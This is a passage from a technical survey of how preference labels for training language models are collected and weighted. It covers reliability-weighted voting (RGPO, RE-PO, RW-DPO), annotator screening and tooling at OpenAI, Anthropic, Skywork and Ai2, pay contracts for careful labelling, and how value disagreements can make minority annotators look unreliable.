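Under the Boltzmann model, a labeller's log-odds of being correct are βΔ. Everyone voting on a pair faces the same gap Δ, so the correct weights are proportional to β whatever the gap is. Weights based on average accuracy would not be correct for every gap. With weights proportional to β, the doctor's vote counts as much as those of four careful laypeople or eight hurried workers on any pair.

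The developer has to estimate the accuracies, and small errors in estimates near 100% change the log-odds a lot. An annotator who gets all ten test items right would get an infinite weight. Counting one extra success and one extra failure for each annotator reduces this weight to 2.40. Like a simple majority vote, the rule fails when annotators share a bias.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

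Huang and colleagues combine weighted votes with weights on training examples in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It works as follows:

1. Use the Dawid–Skene method, as described earlier, to estimate each annotator's reliability and the probability of each possible label (A, B or a tie) for every pair.
2. Give each pair its most probable label, and discard the pair if that label is a tie.
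3. Among the annotators who didn't vote for a tie, add up the reliabilities on each side and divide by the total. This gives the weighted shares P_A and P_B.
4. Calculate a consistency score, s = 1 − H, where H = −P_A log₂ P_A − P_B log₂ P_B is the entropy of the vote. The score is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
5. Multiply the pair's DPO penalty by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), with λ normally set to 1.

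Suppose the doctor (90% accurate) and the layperson (80%) prefer the cautious ibuprofen answer, A, and three hurried workers (60% each) prefer the smooth one, B. If we ignore ties and assume A and B are equally likely to be better before seeing the votes, step 2 gives A a 91% probability of being better. Step 3, however, weights each vote in proportion to the labeller's reliability, so A scores 1.7 and B scores 1.8. A's share is only 49%, and the consistency score is almost zero. RGPO therefore trains on the right label but gives it almost the same weight as an evenly split vote.

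| Vote | Weighted share for the inferred label | Consistency score | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1, equal reliabilities | 80% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2, equal reliabilities | 60% | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 3 to 2, with the doctor and layperson outvoted | 49% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

With the 91% from step 2, the entropy formula would have given a multiplier of 0.76. The mismatch is probably common, because most MultiPref annotators have reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.8. Within that range, step 3 gives the most reliable annotator only 1.6 times the weight of the least reliable, so the weighted vote differs little from an unweighted one.

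With this formula, the multiplier never falls below one half. Step 2 removes pairs with an inferred tie, but any other contested pair keeps at least 57% of the influence of a unanimous one. (An appendix also mentions normalizing the output to between 0 and 1. If that means stretching the multipliers over the whole range, the most contested pairs would count for nothing.)

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They added RGPO to DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The baselines used unweighted votes. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates before and after adding RGPO. This benchmark compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 model and corrects for length.

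| Training | Llama, MultiPref | Qwen, MultiPref | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Qwen, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 49.1% | 30.3% | 49.1% |
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3% | 50.8 → 52.0% | 28.8 → 31.8% | 44.3 → 46.4% |
| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3% | 73.1 → 80.1% | 28.6 → 40.3% | 31.0 → 38.5% |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9% | 54.6 → 55.8% | 38.7 → 38.8% | 47.6 → 48.2% |

All twelve length-corrected win rates rose. Including uncorrected win rates and results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, 32 of 36 results improved, 15 of them significantly. The largest gain, for SimPO with Llama on HelpSteer2, is mostly a partial recovery from a failed training run. Without the length correction, SimPO had cut Llama's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO raised it to only 25.6%. Every Qwen model trained on HelpSteer2 also did worse in the table than Qwen with no preference training.

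Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using DPO with Llama on MultiPref.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted votes, no multiplier | 35.55% | 43.7% |
| Multiplier only | 35.77% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 37.48% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.30% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels. The evidence for the multiplier is weak. The AlpacaEval 2 result varied between 36.1% and 39.1% across values of λ with no clear trend, and three of the six settings did worse than using no multiplier. The best setting was λ = 3, where the multiplier ranges only from 0.50 to 0.66.

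The inferred labels may help mainly by removing contested pairs. They raise the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, which leaves 19% fewer pairs for training. Training time also fell by 19%, which Huang and colleagues count as a gain in efficiency. As a control, Huang and colleagues discarded the labels that annotators had marked as unsure. This helped less than RGPO, but it removed only 4% of the labels. A better control would discard as many pairs as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest unweighted votes.

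### Weighting individual labels

RGPO gives one multiplier to a whole pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead estimate the probability that each label is correct, using Crowd-BT's assumption about errors. If the language model being trained gives the chosen answer a probability p of being better, and the annotator's reliability is η, the label is correct with probability

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

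Suppose p is 30%. A label from an annotator with 90% reliability has a 79% chance of being correct, and one from an annotator with 60% reliability has a 39% chance. Training moves the model's 30% towards these values, so the more reliable annotator's label has a much larger effect. The method then updates each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels and repeats the process.

Under Cao and colleagues' formula, a label can reverse the direction of training only if its annotator does worse than chance, although they write that a label with a very low w does this. If an annotator's η is above one half, w is always higher than p, so a suspicious label still trains the model towards the recorded preference, but weakly. The method generally improved DPO and three related algorithms, by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.

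### What the dataset has to contain

The options depend on what the developer recorded when collecting the labels.

| Labels per pair | Annotator identities | What the developer can weight |
|---|---|---|
| Several | Recorded | Annotators, votes and pairs |
| One | Recorded | Annotators, through a shared reward model |
| Several | Missing | Pairs, by how evenly the votes split |
| One | Missing | Pairs, by whether the trained model disagrees with the label |

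Weighting annotators by their consistency requires still more data. Ghafouri and colleagues list the data each of their checks needs, such as items repeated across sessions or reworded versions of the same item, and a developer can't add these after the annotators have left.

If each pair has only one label and no labeller identities were recorded, the data can't show which labellers to trust. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate how accurately a developer who knows the true reward gap could tell whether a single label was reversed. If the developer thinks a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible guess is still wrong 27% of the time at a gap of 1. The error falls to 1% only at a gap of 4.6.

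RW-DPO gives every label full weight at first, then reduces the weight of labels that the trained model strongly contradicts. It was tested on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels reversed at random. A separate reward model compared the results with those of ordinary DPO trained on the original labels. With 30% of labels reversed, RW-DPO won 55% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 35%.

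Finding reversed labels can't explain all of RW-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO. It flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unaltered ones. Another method, PLC-DPO, had almost the same average win rate, although its corrections were no more likely than chance to be on reversed labels. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were reversed, so part of the benefit may come from training less strongly on difficult pairs.

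Random reversals are also the easiest kind of error for such a method to handle. If annotators make the same mistake throughout a subject, the model learns the mistake and predicts the same wrong labels. In simulations where reversals depended on a feature of the pair, RW-DPO reduced the angle between the learned and true weights only from 0.59 to 0.57, while training on corrected labels gave an angle of 0.15.

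Recording who gave each label and collecting several labels per pair doesn't help either if nobody competent judged the subject. Suppose three hurried workers are right 80% of the time overall, but choose the fluent wrong answer on 70% of medical pairs. If all three choose the same answer about ibuprofen, log-odds weights based on their overall accuracy give it a 98% chance of being correct. The true chance is 7% if they err independently. RGPO would give the pair its highest multiplier because the vote was unanimous. A negative weight on medical questions would correct the error, but the developer would first need a doctor's labels to learn that the workers are usually wrong about medicine.

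## How do developers choose annotators in practice?

In publicly described projects, developers choose annotators mainly when hiring, so a dataset can include doctors' labels only if the developer hired doctors. Developers then rely on instructions, checks and occasional dismissals to maintain quality. When they match annotators to work after hiring, they use broad pools, as OpenAI did when it trained separate annotators for Reddit posts and news articles.

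### Screening tests

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT in 2022 is a well-documented early case. As Coyne describes it, candidates went through several tests:

- They flagged sensitive speech in a small set of prompts that the researchers had put together.
- They ranked answers, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated to give each candidate a "demonstration score".
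- They assessed their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups of people.

The InstructGPT team used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off for rejecting candidates. That is a high bar for preference comparisons. In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a typical researcher would have fallen below the cut-off on that task. Even after screening, the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

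A short test also often misclassifies candidates near the cut-off. With 50 items and a 75% cut-off, a candidate whose true agreement rate is 80% has a 19% chance of failing, and one whose true rate is 70% has a 22% chance of passing.

In the same year, Anthropic took almost the opposite approach. It chose crowdworkers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the chatbot, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. It also let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. These crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers 63% of the time, which is lower than OpenAI's figures, but the tasks and the people compared were different, so the figures don't show which approach was better.

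Other teams focused on instructing their annotators. In 2019, an OpenAI team led by Ziegler gave its annotators about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had labelled. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked annotators whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice.

Coyne finds that developers' reasons for such choices are often "partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". This finding is based mostly on papers from 2019 to 2022, and commercial practice may have changed since. InstructGPT's instructions to annotators were also vague. They called for helpful, truthful and harmless answers without making clear whether annotators should apply company policy, community standards or their own view. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. If so, an agreement test will reject some careful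 annotators because they read the instructions differently.

### The same people with better tools

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Skywork, an AI developer, trained a series of reward models on 26 million pairs, only a small fraction of which were judged by people. The team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, who worked unpaid. Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70, and completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. In total, they made roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgements, costing between about $8,000 and $82,000.

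For each pair, a language model first described the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. It also wrote a guideline for judging that pair, which the annotators followed instead of just reporting which answer they liked. The team measured how much this helped by having the same annotators label three sets of pairs under different conditions, then training a reward model on each set.

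| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The above, plus the model's description and guideline | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and chatbots | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so chance could explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2. The same people gave much more useful labels when they had better tools, whereas selection algorithms usually treat β as a fixed trait of the annotator. A developer with a mediocre pool of annotators might therefore gain more by changing their working conditions than by changing which annotator labels which pair.

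Skywork also uses tools in place of specialists. Some prompts are too technical for non-experts to judge, and Liu and colleagues consider language models with tools the only practical option for these unless the developer pays for expensive expert annotation. The chatbot's users are another possible source of expertise. Cai and Li argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, though a company that relies on them no longer chooses its annotators.

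### Paying for careful work

A hiring test measures how well people judge when they know that someone is watching. Once they start work, the company can't see how carefully they read. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model the problem as a contract between a company and an annotator. The annotator chooses η, the share of pairs to judge with care instead of by coin toss. More care takes more effort, and each further increase costs at least as much effort as the one before. The company benefits from care but sees it only through a sample of n checked labels, each of which passes with probability

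(1 + cη)/2.

A label passes a check if it matches an expert's label or the annotator's own earlier answer to the same pair. The number c measures how informative a check is. At c = 0, every annotator passes half the time, however careful they are, while at c = 1, an annotator who is always careful always passes.

The contract works in three steps:

1. The company announces how pay will depend on the results of the checks.
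2. The annotator turns the job down or chooses the η that gives the best balance between expected pay and effort.
3. The company checks n labels and pays accordingly.

The company's loss is the difference between what it gains from this arrangement and what it would gain if it could see η and pay for it directly. All of this loss comes from luck in the checks. Annotators who dislike uncertain pay will accept it only if the average is higher, and the company has to pay the extra. If annotators didn't mind the risk, basing pay on a single check could eliminate the loss, because they would care only about their average pay.

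In the earlier example, an annotator who is always careful matches the expert on 82% of pairs, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches on 75.6%. These rates correspond to a c of 0.64. If the annotator values the extra effort of always being careful at $60 a week, the company has to pay at least $9.40 per percentage point of the pass rate to make that effort worthwhile. With 25 checks a week, chance alone gives the pass rate a standard deviation of about 7.7 points, which is $72 in pay. This falls to $36 with 100 checks and $18 with 400.

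The extra pay that annotators need for this risk is roughly proportional to the square of those amounts. If they want an extra $16 a week with 25 checks, they will want $4 with 100 checks and $1 with 400. Liu and colleagues prove that with linear pay, which rises steadily with the pass rate, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and that no other form of contract can make it shrink at a faster rate.

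Companies often prefer a simpler scheme that pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes enough checks. Under this scheme, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). A little more care improves an annotator's chance of a bonus most when their expected score is close to the threshold, so annotators aim somewhat above it and stop where more care would hardly help. They can still miss the bonus through bad luck, and the chance of this falls slowly as the number of checks grows. The table uses these rates to compare each scheme's loss with its own loss at 100 checks.

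| Checked labels | Linear pay | Pass/fail bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 25% | 44% |
| 1,600 | 6% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 7% |

The advantage of linear pay depends on annotators being able to adjust their care by small amounts. Frick and colleagues showed in 2023 that a pass/fail bonus works best when people choose among only a few levels of effort. Care in reading seems closer to a sliding scale. The theory matters even if annotators don't fine-tune their care, because an annotator who sometimes skims is still choosing a value of η.

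Better checks reduce the loss in the same way as more checks. With linear pay, the loss is inversely proportional to n times the Fisher information in one check, which is

c² / (1 − c²η²).

If annotators repeat their own answers reliably enough for c to be 0.9, a repeated pair gives about six times as much information about a fully careful annotator as an expert check with c = 0.64. Expert checks give much less information on close pairs. If the expert and the annotator each pick the better answer only 60% of the time, c is 0.04 for an expert check. The always-careful annotator then passes only 0.4 percentage points more often than the other, so the company would have to pay $150 for each percentage point. With 100 checks, luck would move weekly pay by about $750, which few annotators could accept.

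### Why checks and bonuses need each other

In this model, checks have no effect on an annotator who receives fixed pay and cannot lose the job. The annotator tosses a coin on every pair to save effort, and the checks only let the company measure precisely how bad the labels are. A threat of dismissal would act as an incentive, much like a pass/fail bonus. A bonus without checks doesn't help either, because the company has nothing to base it on. Liu and colleagues therefore describe checks and contracts as complementary. Their argument follows from their assumptions, and their numerical results are also calculated from assumed functions for effort and the value of money, so neither shows how paid annotators would respond.

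A company needs about 440 expert checks to tell the two annotators in the example apart, but a bonus scheme can use far fewer. If each check costs 50 cents and annotators want the compensation for risk given above, the combined cost of checks and compensation is lowest at about 28 checks a week. That is too few to judge any one annotator reliably in a given week, but careful work still pays off for annotators on average.

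The number of checks needed per annotator matters for small teams. Skywork's annotators each completed an average of at least 100 to 150 pairs a week, so 440 checks per person could take up to a month's output. A scheme based on 28 checks per person would be possible but expensive.

The weakness of these bonuses is that careless annotators may not answer at random. An annotator paid for consistency could collect the full bonus by always choosing the longer answer, while one paid for matching an expert has a reason to copy the expert's biases. Neither bonus would give annotators medical knowledge they lack.

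### Annotators who use AI

Annotators can also save effort by pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its choice. Consistency checks will rarely catch this if the chatbot makes the same choice each time. If several annotators use the same chatbot, the Dawid–Skene method will rate them as accurate because they agree with each other. A bonus based on consistency or mutual agreement would then reward annotators for copying.

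Skywork allowed its annotators to use AI but prohibited full reliance on a model and made the annotator responsible for the final judgement. Annotators could consult chatbots and models specialised in mathematics or code, had to check facts with a search engine, and had a model run any code whose correctness was in doubt. To save time on pairs with objective answers, the team had language models judge whether each answer was correct before the annotators read it. A tired annotator could copy the model's judgement, and the resulting label would look the same as a careful one.

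Liu and colleagues compared labelling methods by relabelling pairs from their human-verified set and measuring how often each method matched the original human labels. They did this separately for objective pairs, whose labels are uncontroversial, and subjective pairs, on which people might reasonably disagree.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% | 63% |
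| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Model with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Model with human curation and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

By these figures, an annotator who secretly copied a model's verdicts would match the reference 6 points less often than an unaided person on objective pairs, and 13 points less often on subjective ones. To tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way, a developer would need to check about 510 objective labels but only about 130 subjective ones. Subjective pairs are therefore better for detecting copying, as long as the developer doesn't mistake an honest annotator's unusual opinions for copying. Stronger models may match the reference more often, which would make copying harder to detect but also less harmful.

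Human curation raised the model's agreement with the reference by 12 points on objective pairs and 14 on subjective ones. The model with human curation agreed with the reference more often than unaided people did on objective pairs (87% against 81%), but only about as often on subjective pairs (77% against 76%).

The comparison also favours methods that use AI, because the annotators who produced the reference labels had AI tools. The highest figures need particular caution because the examples shown to the model came from the same human-verified set as the labels it had to match, so a near-duplicate could have revealed the answer.

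### A person or a model for each pair

If people are better on some pairs and models on others, a developer can choose between them pair by pair. This is annotator selection with a pool of two, in which one "annotator" is a language model and the other is everybody else. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a system of this kind from Ai2, an AI research institute. It works on whole datasets:

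1. Collect both human labels and a GPT-4 label for every pair in a dataset. Ai2 built MultiPref for this purpose, recruiting people through the crowdwork platform Prolific.
2. Make many different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels. For each one, count how many of the human-labelled pairs have certain features, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers.
3. Train a reward model on each mixture and record its score on RewardBench.
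4. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts the score from the counts.
5. Use the regression to predict the scores of new mixtures without training on them, and choose the mixture with the highest prediction.

On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone. Ai2 found similar patterns on three other datasets. Ai2 also used the regression to estimate how much the score would change if a person labelled a particular pair instead of GPT-4. The gain tended to be larger for prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or made a moderate number of demands. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a human labeller, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model.

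The 37% figure alone doesn't establish that routing helped, because a mixture could beat all-human labels simply if GPT-4's labels were better on most pairs, whichever pairs went to people. To tell whether routing helped, a developer has to compare it with a mixture in which the same number of pairs, chosen at random, go to people.

The choice of benchmark also matters. When Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models, they found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently carry over to other benchmarks. A router trained to maximise RewardBench may therefore raise that score without improving results elsewhere. The router is also expensive to set up, because the regression needs pairs with both kinds of label and a trained reward model for every mixture, so any saving has to come from later datasets.

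Skywork divided the work between people and models differently. In each of eight rounds, people labelled some pairs and the team tested the current reward model on them. For every human-labelled pair, the system retrieved similar unlabelled pairs from a large pool. It retrieved up to eight where the reward model was wrong and fewer where the model was right and confident. If the reward model gave the correct answer a probability of 90%, for example, the system retrieved only one. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide.

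Skywork's human annotators worked mostly on objective and uncontroversial pairs, and the team discarded any pair that an annotator couldn't decide. Ai2's results suggest that people are best used on moderately difficult prompts, so the two projects recommend different priorities. Skywork's approach makes the labels cleaner, but the human examples then guide the models least on the pairs where the models agreed with people least often.

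In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, whereas human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs improved their filtering by 0.9 points. These results look less favourable to models than Ai2's, but Ai2 used crowdworkers, while Skywork's annotators had detailed guidelines, search engines and chatbots. The right share of human labels seems to depend heavily on their quality.

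A cheaper approach is to train a small model to imitate the annotators. In Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, the small model learns from 20% to 30% of the human labels and then labels the remaining pairs. If its scores for the two answers differ by g, the pair's weight in training the larger model is

2(σ(g) − 0.5).

The weight is 0 when the small model rates the answers equally, 0.24 at a difference of 0.5, and 0.91 at a difference of 3. On HH-RLHF, a larger model trained this way did better than one trained with ordinary DPO on the full set of human labels.

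One plausible reason is that the small model averages over many annotators, so their random errors partly cancel out. It would still learn any bias they share, and might reproduce it with high confidence. Afzali and colleagues measured success by how often an existing reward model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's, so it is not known whether people would prefer the trained model's answers. They ran each experiment once, so the variation between runs is also unknown. The method gives little weight to pairs on which the small model has low confidence. A developer with money left for human labels could send those pairs to human annotators.

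### Algorithms choosing among real people

None of these projects used an algorithm to choose among individual annotators during labelling. Ai2's system chose between existing human and GPT-4 labels, and treated all the human annotators as one source. Skywork's system chose which pairs to label. Cai and Li filter users' labels after collecting them. Researchers used simulated annotators, past ratings or language models to test the selection algorithms for reward learning described earlier.

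A live trial can be small. A developer could split a set of pairs at random, let the algorithm choose an annotator for each pair in one half, and assign annotators at random in the other. Both halves would use the same pool of annotators at the same pay, and experts who didn't know which half a pair came from would check the labels. If selection raised agreement with the experts from 81% to 85%, about 1,900 checked pairs in each half would be enough to detect the difference, with a 5% chance each of a false positive and a false negative. At Skywork's highest estimated cost of $0.70 a pair, the labels would cost under $3,000, though the expert checks would add more. Testing whether the reward model also improved would take a larger trial, with a reward model trained on each half and several repetitions to measure the effect of chance.

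## What if annotators disagree about values rather than make mistakes?

Comparing labels with an expert's, as in the trial just described, makes sense only if each pair has a correct answer. The selection algorithms all assume this, since they model annotators as sharing one true reward and differing only in error. Freedman and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and leave differences in values to social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The assumption is reasonable for a question about ibuprofen, but less so when a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal and one answer stresses personal choice while the other stresses protecting vulnerable patients.

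### How a minority comes to look unreliable

Suppose 30% of the questions in a project are contested, with 60% of the annotators holding one view and 40% the opposite view. The remaining questions are factual. Each annotator chooses the correct answer to a factual question, or the answer that fits their own values on a contested one, 90% of the time.

With enough labels per question, the Dawid–Skene method treats the majority's view as the true label on the contested questions, so it estimates each majority member's accuracy at 90%. Minority members match the inferred labels on 90% of the factual questions but only 10% of the contested ones, so their estimated accuracy is 66%. Under the log-odds rule, a majority member's vote gets a weight of 2.20 and a minority member's gets 0.66.

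These weights also apply to the factual questions, where both groups are equally accurate. If two minority members choose answer A to a factual question and one majority member chooses B, the weighted vote picks B by 2.20 to 1.33, even though A has a 90% chance of being right.

| Share of questions contested | Estimated accuracy of the minority | Weight of a minority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
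| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 26% | −1.05 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

Once the groups disagree on more than half of the questions, the minority's weight turns negative, so their votes count in reverse. If 80% of the questions are contested, their votes are also reversed on the 20% that are factual, and a correct answer from a minority member counts as evidence for the wrong answer.

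Selection can exclude the minority altogether. If the developer assigns annotators at random, 58% of the labels on a contested question favour the majority's answer, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.32 between the two answers' scores. If the developer stops asking annotators with low scores, 90% of the labels favour the majority's answer and the gap grows to 2.20. The reward model learns the same gap for a factual question, so its scores would not distinguish a 60–40 split over assisted dying from a settled matter of fact.

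Other algorithms would keep asking the minority and reverse their answers. The information in an answer depends on β², so an annotator with a β of −2 is as informative as one with a β of 2. Hosseini and colleagues intended a negative β to represent "adversarial" annotators, who systematically prefer the worse option. But honest people with opposite values would produce the same labels. The larger group sets the direction of the reward, so the algorithm treats the smaller group as adversarial.

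Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar minority. They created 150 annotators, put 20% of them in the minority, and collected five labels for each of 500 items. They varied the share of contested items and how often annotators answered at random. As the share of contested items rose, the Dawid–Skene method and four alternatives, including a simple majority vote, remained accurate about the majority's views but became less accurate about the minority's. Estimates of individual competence also got worse. Those from MACE, a later relative of the Dawid–Skene method, had a correlation of only 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.81 for a method that allowed each group its own correct answers.

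### Opinions that the question creates

The example assumes that both groups hold firm views. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine people's preferences, because some recorded preferences are artefacts of how the question was asked. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. People who have no opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can change a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

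The paper sorts annotators' responses into four types and proposes a different treatment for each:

- If the annotator has no real opinion, the developer should exclude the response or reduce its weight.
- If the annotator made up an opinion on the spot, the developer should improve the question and interpret the answer with caution.
- If the task confused the annotator, the developer should fix the task or screen annotators better.
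- If the preference is genuine, the developer should train on it, and can use methods that represent disagreement.

To tell disagreements about values from mistakes, Ghafouri and colleagues propose the consistency tests described earlier, which a genuine preference should pass. For example, one PRISM participant rated a chatbot's neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers suggest that the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If two people had given those ratings, the difference would have looked like a disagreement about values.

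Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a developer cannot distinguish value disagreements from mistakes using a single forced choice per person, however many people answer. The table shows three pools of annotators that each choose answer A 58% of the time.

| Pool | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | Would abstain if allowed |
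|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A, 40% prefer B, and each chooses their preferred answer 90% of the time | 49% | 18% | 0% |
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 49% | 49% | 0% |
| 16% prefer A, and the rest have no preference and toss a coin | 49% | 42% | 84% |

In the first pool, the developer must decide whose view to follow. In the second, averaging more labels is enough. In the third, most people have nothing to contribute, and the developer might do better to ask a different question. The developer can tell the first pool from the second by repeating the question, and can identify the third by allowing people to abstain.

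The difference between the first two columns of percentages measures how much of the disagreement is stable. It is 31 points in the first pool, zero in the second and 7 in the third. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, and their formal guarantee can require thousands of repeated answers to a single question. A developer could more realistically average the difference over many questions on one subject. The method also assumes that repeated answers are independent once a person's views are fixed. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will make disagreement look more stable than it is.

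Stable disagreement is not always about values, since people can be consistently wrong about facts. Consistency tests show whether an annotator holds a view, but the developer still has to decide whether it is the kind of view that can be wrong.

### How much disagreement is stable?

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 136 of them, or 20%, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, where they compared requests with similar meanings, the figure was 36% of 673 cases. Some of those requests differed in how harmful they were, so not every difference in ratings is an inconsistency.

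The PRISM figure may be too low. The paper gives an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases. If 80% of the differences were below 15 points, the rest would have to average at least 59, but inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges differed by only 35 points on average. The paper also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of their cases.

Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, explained to one another why their labels differed. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted one another's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted a comment differently. Explaining their labels may have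 encouraged them to agree, so the original disagreements may have been firmer than these figures suggest.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports an even larger shift. Two annotators rated how subjective some texts were and showed little agreement. When they rated the same texts again, the correlation between their ratings was 0.68. Each annotator's new ratings matched the other's new ratings more closely than their own first ones. Some of this would happen by chance, because the texts included ones with unusually large initial disagreements, which tend to shrink on a second attempt.

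But disagreement can persist as more people answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes an earlier study where this happened when people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and noise alone could not explain the disagreement.

If people in PRISM have stable and different preferences, a model trained on each person's own ratings should please that person more than a model trained on everyone's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this by inviting 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, to return two years later. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

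- a generic model
- a generic model with a description of the participant in its prompt
- a model trained on the pooled PRISM ratings
- a model trained on the same ratings that also learned a separate profile for each participant

Participants preferred both trained models to the other two, but learning individual profiles gave only a marginal gain over pooling. This suggests that most of what a developer can learn from PRISM is shared preferences. It doesn't suggest that people's values are mostly alike, because the dataset has only about 46 ratings per person and preferences may have changed in two years. The pooled model can also adapt to individuals to some extent, because people with different values ask different questions.

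PRISM's answers may also be too similar to reveal differences in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that standard training methods struggled to learn value preferences from PRISM for this reason. If all four answers reflect the same outlook, an annotator's choice among them cannot show whether they prefer a traditional or a secular one.

PRISM also contains a profile of each participant, including their background and a short statement of how they want AI to behave. These profiles are a poor substitute for asking participants which responses they prefer. In *Drift* (2025), GPT-4-turbo predicted participants' individual choices only about 57% of the time from their descriptions of themselves and their preferences.

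### Three roles for an annotator

To decide whether a stable disagreement counts as an error, a developer must first decide what the annotators are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles, each of which justifies a different kind of selection. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can give evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority on behalf of a population, as a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

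| Role | Coyne's example | Whom to select | Is agreement a fair test of annotators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the designers would | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Is this statement about a medication dose correct? | People with expertise in the subject | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | No |
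| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | A random or representative sample | No |

The selection algorithms suit the first two rows. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, β measures how closely they follow the designers' preferences, and selection is meant to drop people who hold other views. OpenAI's cut-off of 75% agreement for InstructGPT fits this case, because its researchers said they were aligning the system to their own preferences. If annotators give evidence about facts, β measures expertise, as with the doctor.

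In the last two rows, dropping the minority removes the information or legitimacy the developer wanted. Coyne calls it "majoritarian collapse" when a system fails to account for a minority's preferences despite an ethical reason to consider them. A developer could still choose annotators actively in these cases, but the aim would be to fill gaps in the sample.

Coyne argues that annotators can't coherently both have authority and extend the designers' judgement, because choosing people for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that gives them authority. A developer who chose annotators this way and then claimed that the public had decided would be shifting responsibility onto people who never had a free choice. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury, for example, has authority partly because its members are chosen at random and partly because its verdicts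 tend to be right.

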